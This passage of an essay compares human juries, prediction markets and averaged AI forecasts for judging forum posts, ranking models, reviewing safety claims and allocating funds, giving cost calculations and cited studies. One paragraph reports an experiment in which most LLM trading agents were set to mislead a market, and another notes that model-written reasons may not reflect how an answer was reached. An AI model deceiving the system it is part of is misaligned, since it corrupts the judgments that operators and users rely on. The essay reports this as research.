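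To be worth its cost, the market has to cut the error rate by more than *ce*/*v*, where *c* is its extra cost per post over the average, *v* is the cost of a verdict, and *e* is the share of doubtful posts the average gets wrong. That threshold is 0.16 points when a verdict costs $500 and 16 points when it costs $5. A 16-point cut is impossible if the average is wrong on only 10% of posts. Because the $20,000 is a fixed cost, the required improvement falls from about 12 points on 1,000 posts to half a point on 100,000.

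The harm from a mistake affects how much the forum should spend in total, but not the choice between the market and extra verdicts, because both prevent the same kind of mistake. Correcting a mistake among the doubtful posts costs about $167 in verdicts, so if a wrongly hidden joke does $20 of harm, the forum should leave those posts to the AI average. Where Kota's models confidently agreed, they were wrong about 2% of the time, so having a jury read such posts is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least about $2,400 of harm.

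An operator who wants only the overall error rate doesn't need a forecast for each post. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a condition for when an AI judge, corrected by a sample of human labels, can estimate a rate more cheaply than a random human audit:

(√*A* + √(*D* × *c*ᴬᴵ/*c*ᴴ))² < *θ*(1 − *θ*)

Here *θ* is the rate, *A* is the noise in correcting the AI judge, *D* is the noise in the judge's own decisions, and *c*ᴬᴵ and *c*ᴴ are the costs of an AI decision and a human label. To estimate a 5% error rate with a standard error of one percentage point, a random audit needs 475 verdicts, which cost $23,750. If *A* is half of *θ*(1 − *θ*), the AI-assisted estimate costs about $12,000. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, using AI scores to organise the human sample, and adding further corrections only if they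 justify their full cost.

### Does trading add accuracy?

Election markets' good record against opinion polls doesn't show that trading beats simply collecting forecasts, because opinion polls ask people how they would vote, not who they think will win. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison of an election market with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

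*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a fairer test. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade on world events or to estimate their probabilities, and compared the results on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the estimates, but giving more weight to people with good records improved on that mean. The study's lead author writes in Scientific American that the weighted estimates had 10–20% less error than the markets, and that about twenty questions were enough to start identifying the better forecasters. The forum could use its 200 verdicts to weight AI models in the same way.

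Trading can also lose information. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with traders' stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. A market could collect these probabilities by asking traders for one whenever they place a bet.

The value of a market also depends on who the forecasters are. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowd prediction systems* that small, elite crowds outperformed larger ones. A forum with a few good forecasters may gain little by opening a market to everyone.

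The replication projects are closer to predicting a jury's verdict, because they also involve forecasting the result of an expensive check. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) studied these projects and found that markets were right on seven more of the 103 findings than surveys were. A gain of seven percentage points would easily justify the cheaper market in the table. But the survey answers were unweighted, and a better way of combining them might have matched the markets.

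Whether traders need real money is also disputed. Servan-Schreiber, who has sold forecasting services for 25 years, argues in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that they don't. He compared a play-money market with a real-money market over an American football season, in a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters. The play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites research with a similar result for sports, but also a study in which real money improved accuracy on other events.

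More trading doesn't reliably help either. An article in Asterisk (2026), by the head of an AI forecasting company, examined thousands of contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days. Important but dull topics attracted few traders. Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations averaged about $8,000 in trades, and one put the chance of a rise in German cases at 3% a week before it happened. A market on a single forum post is unlikely to attract even that much trading by humans.

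### AI traders or AI forecasts?

AI traders could solve this problem because they will study a post for a fraction of a cent. Some theory supports the hope that cheap research makes markets much better. In the model in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), a market's accuracy can jump to 100% as information gets cheaper, while a poll's accuracy rises gradually.

Yet an operator who can use good AI traders can usually ask the same models for their forecasts directly. By 2026 those forecasts were very good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026) made a more direct comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus in *FutureEval Summer 2026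 Results*. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, well within chance, but beat a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points. The forum should therefore choose its models by their past results instead of averaging all available models.

These results may overstate what AI can do without a market. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

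The forum's AI models would have no such price to copy. But the jury's verdict depends mostly on a post the models can read, so it should be easier to predict than next month's news. The forum can test the models by comparing their predictions with the jury's verdicts on the sampled posts.

Traders in liquid markets may still have information or judgement that AI systems lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system with an average squared penalty of 0.126 on such markets, compared with 0.111 for the market price. Combining the two did better than either alone. But a small market traded only by AI systems might just reproduce the answers those systems would have given anyway.

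Two experiments help explain when AI trading is useful. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small Llama model traded on questions about common misconceptions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. The copies made such similar mistakes that ten of them carried only as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were hardly better. Mixing different models made the mistakes overlap less.

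When nine of the ten agents were trying to mislead it, the market was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the agents argued in text instead. A forum that expects attackers to supply most of its models therefore has a reason to prefer a market to debate, though it could also refuse to use models from strangers.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) tested a one-time bet instead of continuous trading. Each model submits a probability and a stake, and the combined forecast weights each probability by its stake. A model that stakes *w* and expects to score *A* points better than the others has an expected profit of *wA* − *cw*², where *c* sets the charge on large stakes. Its best stake is *A*/(2*c*), or zero if it expects to do worse than the others. With *c* at 0.5, a model that expects an advantage of 0.2 stakes 0.2.

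Betting helped most when one model had information that the others lacked. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered research questions, and only one copy received the relevant abstract. A plain average was right 71.7% of the time, while the stake-weighted forecast was right 87.0% of the time. With four different models and no private information, betting raised accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2% on medical exam questions and from 85.2% to 86.8% on a general-knowledge test. A central program with access to every model's internals did about as well as betting in each case. Betting is therefore most useful when the models' owners won't share their information or let the operator inspect their systems.

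Continuous trading can also combine clues held by different traders, but it works less well on harder problems. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI traders private clues that together revealed the answer to a yes-no question. In easy cases, the typical market gave the correct answer a probability close to 100%. That probability fell to 73% in a harder case and to 50%, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. More capable models tested in April 2026 did better in the easier cases but not in the hardest, where traders had to reason through several layers of what the others knew.

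The clues in most forum posts aren't scattered among the models, because every model can read the same text. A market would be more useful for a post in local slang, or for an insult that only a few users recognise as a quotation. The forum could also pay those users for the missing fact, without opening a market on all 10,000 posts.

### Practical limits

The designs also differ in ways that don't appear in a cost per post.

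| | Jury on every item | Sample plus market | Sample plus AI average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Minutes if traders are active, but payouts wait for the jury | Seconds |
| Reasons | Jurors can explain their votes | A price gives no reasons | Models can write reasons, though these may not reflect how they reached the answer |
| Appeal | Another jury | A jury, usually for a deposit | A jury, if the operator allows it |
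| Confidentiality | Jurors see the item | All traders need to see it | The operator can keep it in-house |
| People without capital | Can serve as jurors | Have little influence unless everyone gets the same play money | Can serve as jurors |
| Gambling law | No bets | A risk if traders use real money | No bets |

Reasons matter because the people affected by a decision want to know what to change. The Asterisk article argues that users may prefer a chatbot's forecast to a more accurate market price because the chatbot can explain itself and answer follow-up questions. But a plausible explanation doesn't make a forecast accurate. On Prophet Arena, a University of Chicago site that collects AI forecasts with written reasons, models gave chances from 35% to 75% that AI regulation would become US federal law before 2026, and each model could presumably give sensible-sounding reasons for its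 number.

Play money could solve the access problem. Servan-Schreiber points out that when everyone starts with the same amount, people can gain influence only by being right repeatedly. His play-money market pays $5,000 a year in prizes. But giving everyone the same amount rewards people who open fake accounts, so an anonymous forum would have to check identities.

Real money raises legal problems even if the subject is harmless. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) notes that US gambling laws restrict paying people to forecast. A forum with users in many countries would need legal advice in each before it let them bet, and for a small forum that advice could cost more than the jury. It may be simpler to pay a few selected forecasters for accuracy without asking them to stake anything.

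Public opposition can stop a technically sound market. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency dropped a plan for geopolitical prediction markets after critics in Congress objected to betting on national security. A forum could face similar opposition on a smaller scale if the target of a threatening message learned that strangers were making money by betting on whether it counted as harassment. People also seem reluctant to accept AI averages, given the algorithm's low rating in Martel and colleagues' survey, which didn't ask about markets.

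### Which design suits which task?

For content moderation at scale, the best default is an AI average, with a jury for doubtful posts, appeals and a random sample. Posts are numerous, most are easy, and scams must be dealt with within minutes. The forum could run a small market alongside the average and keep it only if it predicts the jury better. Suppose the two disagree on 6% of posts and the market is right on two-thirds of those, which makes it more accurate overall by two percentage points. A sample of 200 verdicts would contain only about 12 disagreements, so the forum would need roughly 1,000 verdicts to be fairly confident that the market is better. A market becomes more attractive if attackers learn to fool all the models at once, or if many decisions depend on facts that only some users know. If verdicts cost only a dollar or two, the forum should hire more jurors instead.

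Ranking AI models on a narrow skill usually takes few enough outputs that a panel can read them all. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The best system solved nine problems, and the one based on an open-weight model solved none. The organisers also published the experts' reports, which explain the scores in a way a market price could not. There were only 50 solutions, so using a market to predict the grades would have saved the experts little time.

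With 50,000 solutions, the organisers would need a contest scored on secret verdicts, or an AI judge that experts correct. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the value of mixing a cheap rater with an expensive one depends on how often the cheap rater is wrong, how much the expensive rater's scores vary, and whether the cheap rater's errors are larger on some items than others. For example, if the AI judge's mistakes are mostly in geometry, experts can concentrate on those solutions. A market would make sense if outsiders held good private test questions that they would reveal only for a reward. If a program can check the answers, the organisers may not need a panel.

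A single high-stakes safety claim calls for a panel of specialists. Suppose a developer says that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. There is only one claim, so checking only a sample can't save money. Ten specialists working for two weeks at $1,000 a day each would cost $100,000. If wrongly approving the model would do $1 billion of harm, the review pays for itself if it makes that mistake at least 0.01 percentage points less likely.

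A market is a poor substitute here. Traders would need to see evidence that could help an attacker, and a false claim might not come to light for years, if ever. One result can't show whether a price of 90% was well calibrated. AI systems can still help by searching for counterevidence, and the panel could pay outsiders who find a serious flaw. If a regulator received hundreds of similar claims a year, confidential forecasts would help it decide which ones needed the most careful review, but only if it still chose some claims at random for full review.

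Markets have had their most serious trials in dividing money between projects, and the best design depends on the size of the fund. Comparing every pair among 98 projects would take 4,753 verdicts and cost about $238,000 at $50 each, more than two-thirds of Deep Funding's $350,000. Giving each project about ten comparisons takes only 490 verdicts, or $24,500. A panel can make those comparisons, while a contest or an AI average sets draft weights for the thousands of software dependencies and maintainers correct the largest weights.

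A market might be worth adding if the fund were ten times as large, or if people outside the jury knew which projects were quietly failing. The funder would also have to make its projects and results public. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* says that forecasters need a published list of projects and final results, and ideally a week to prepare. Many funders don't want to publish their grants, because new applicants then ask for what others received instead of what they need. For those funders, a private panel with AI forecasts is more realistic, even if a market would predict the panel's judgments slightly better.
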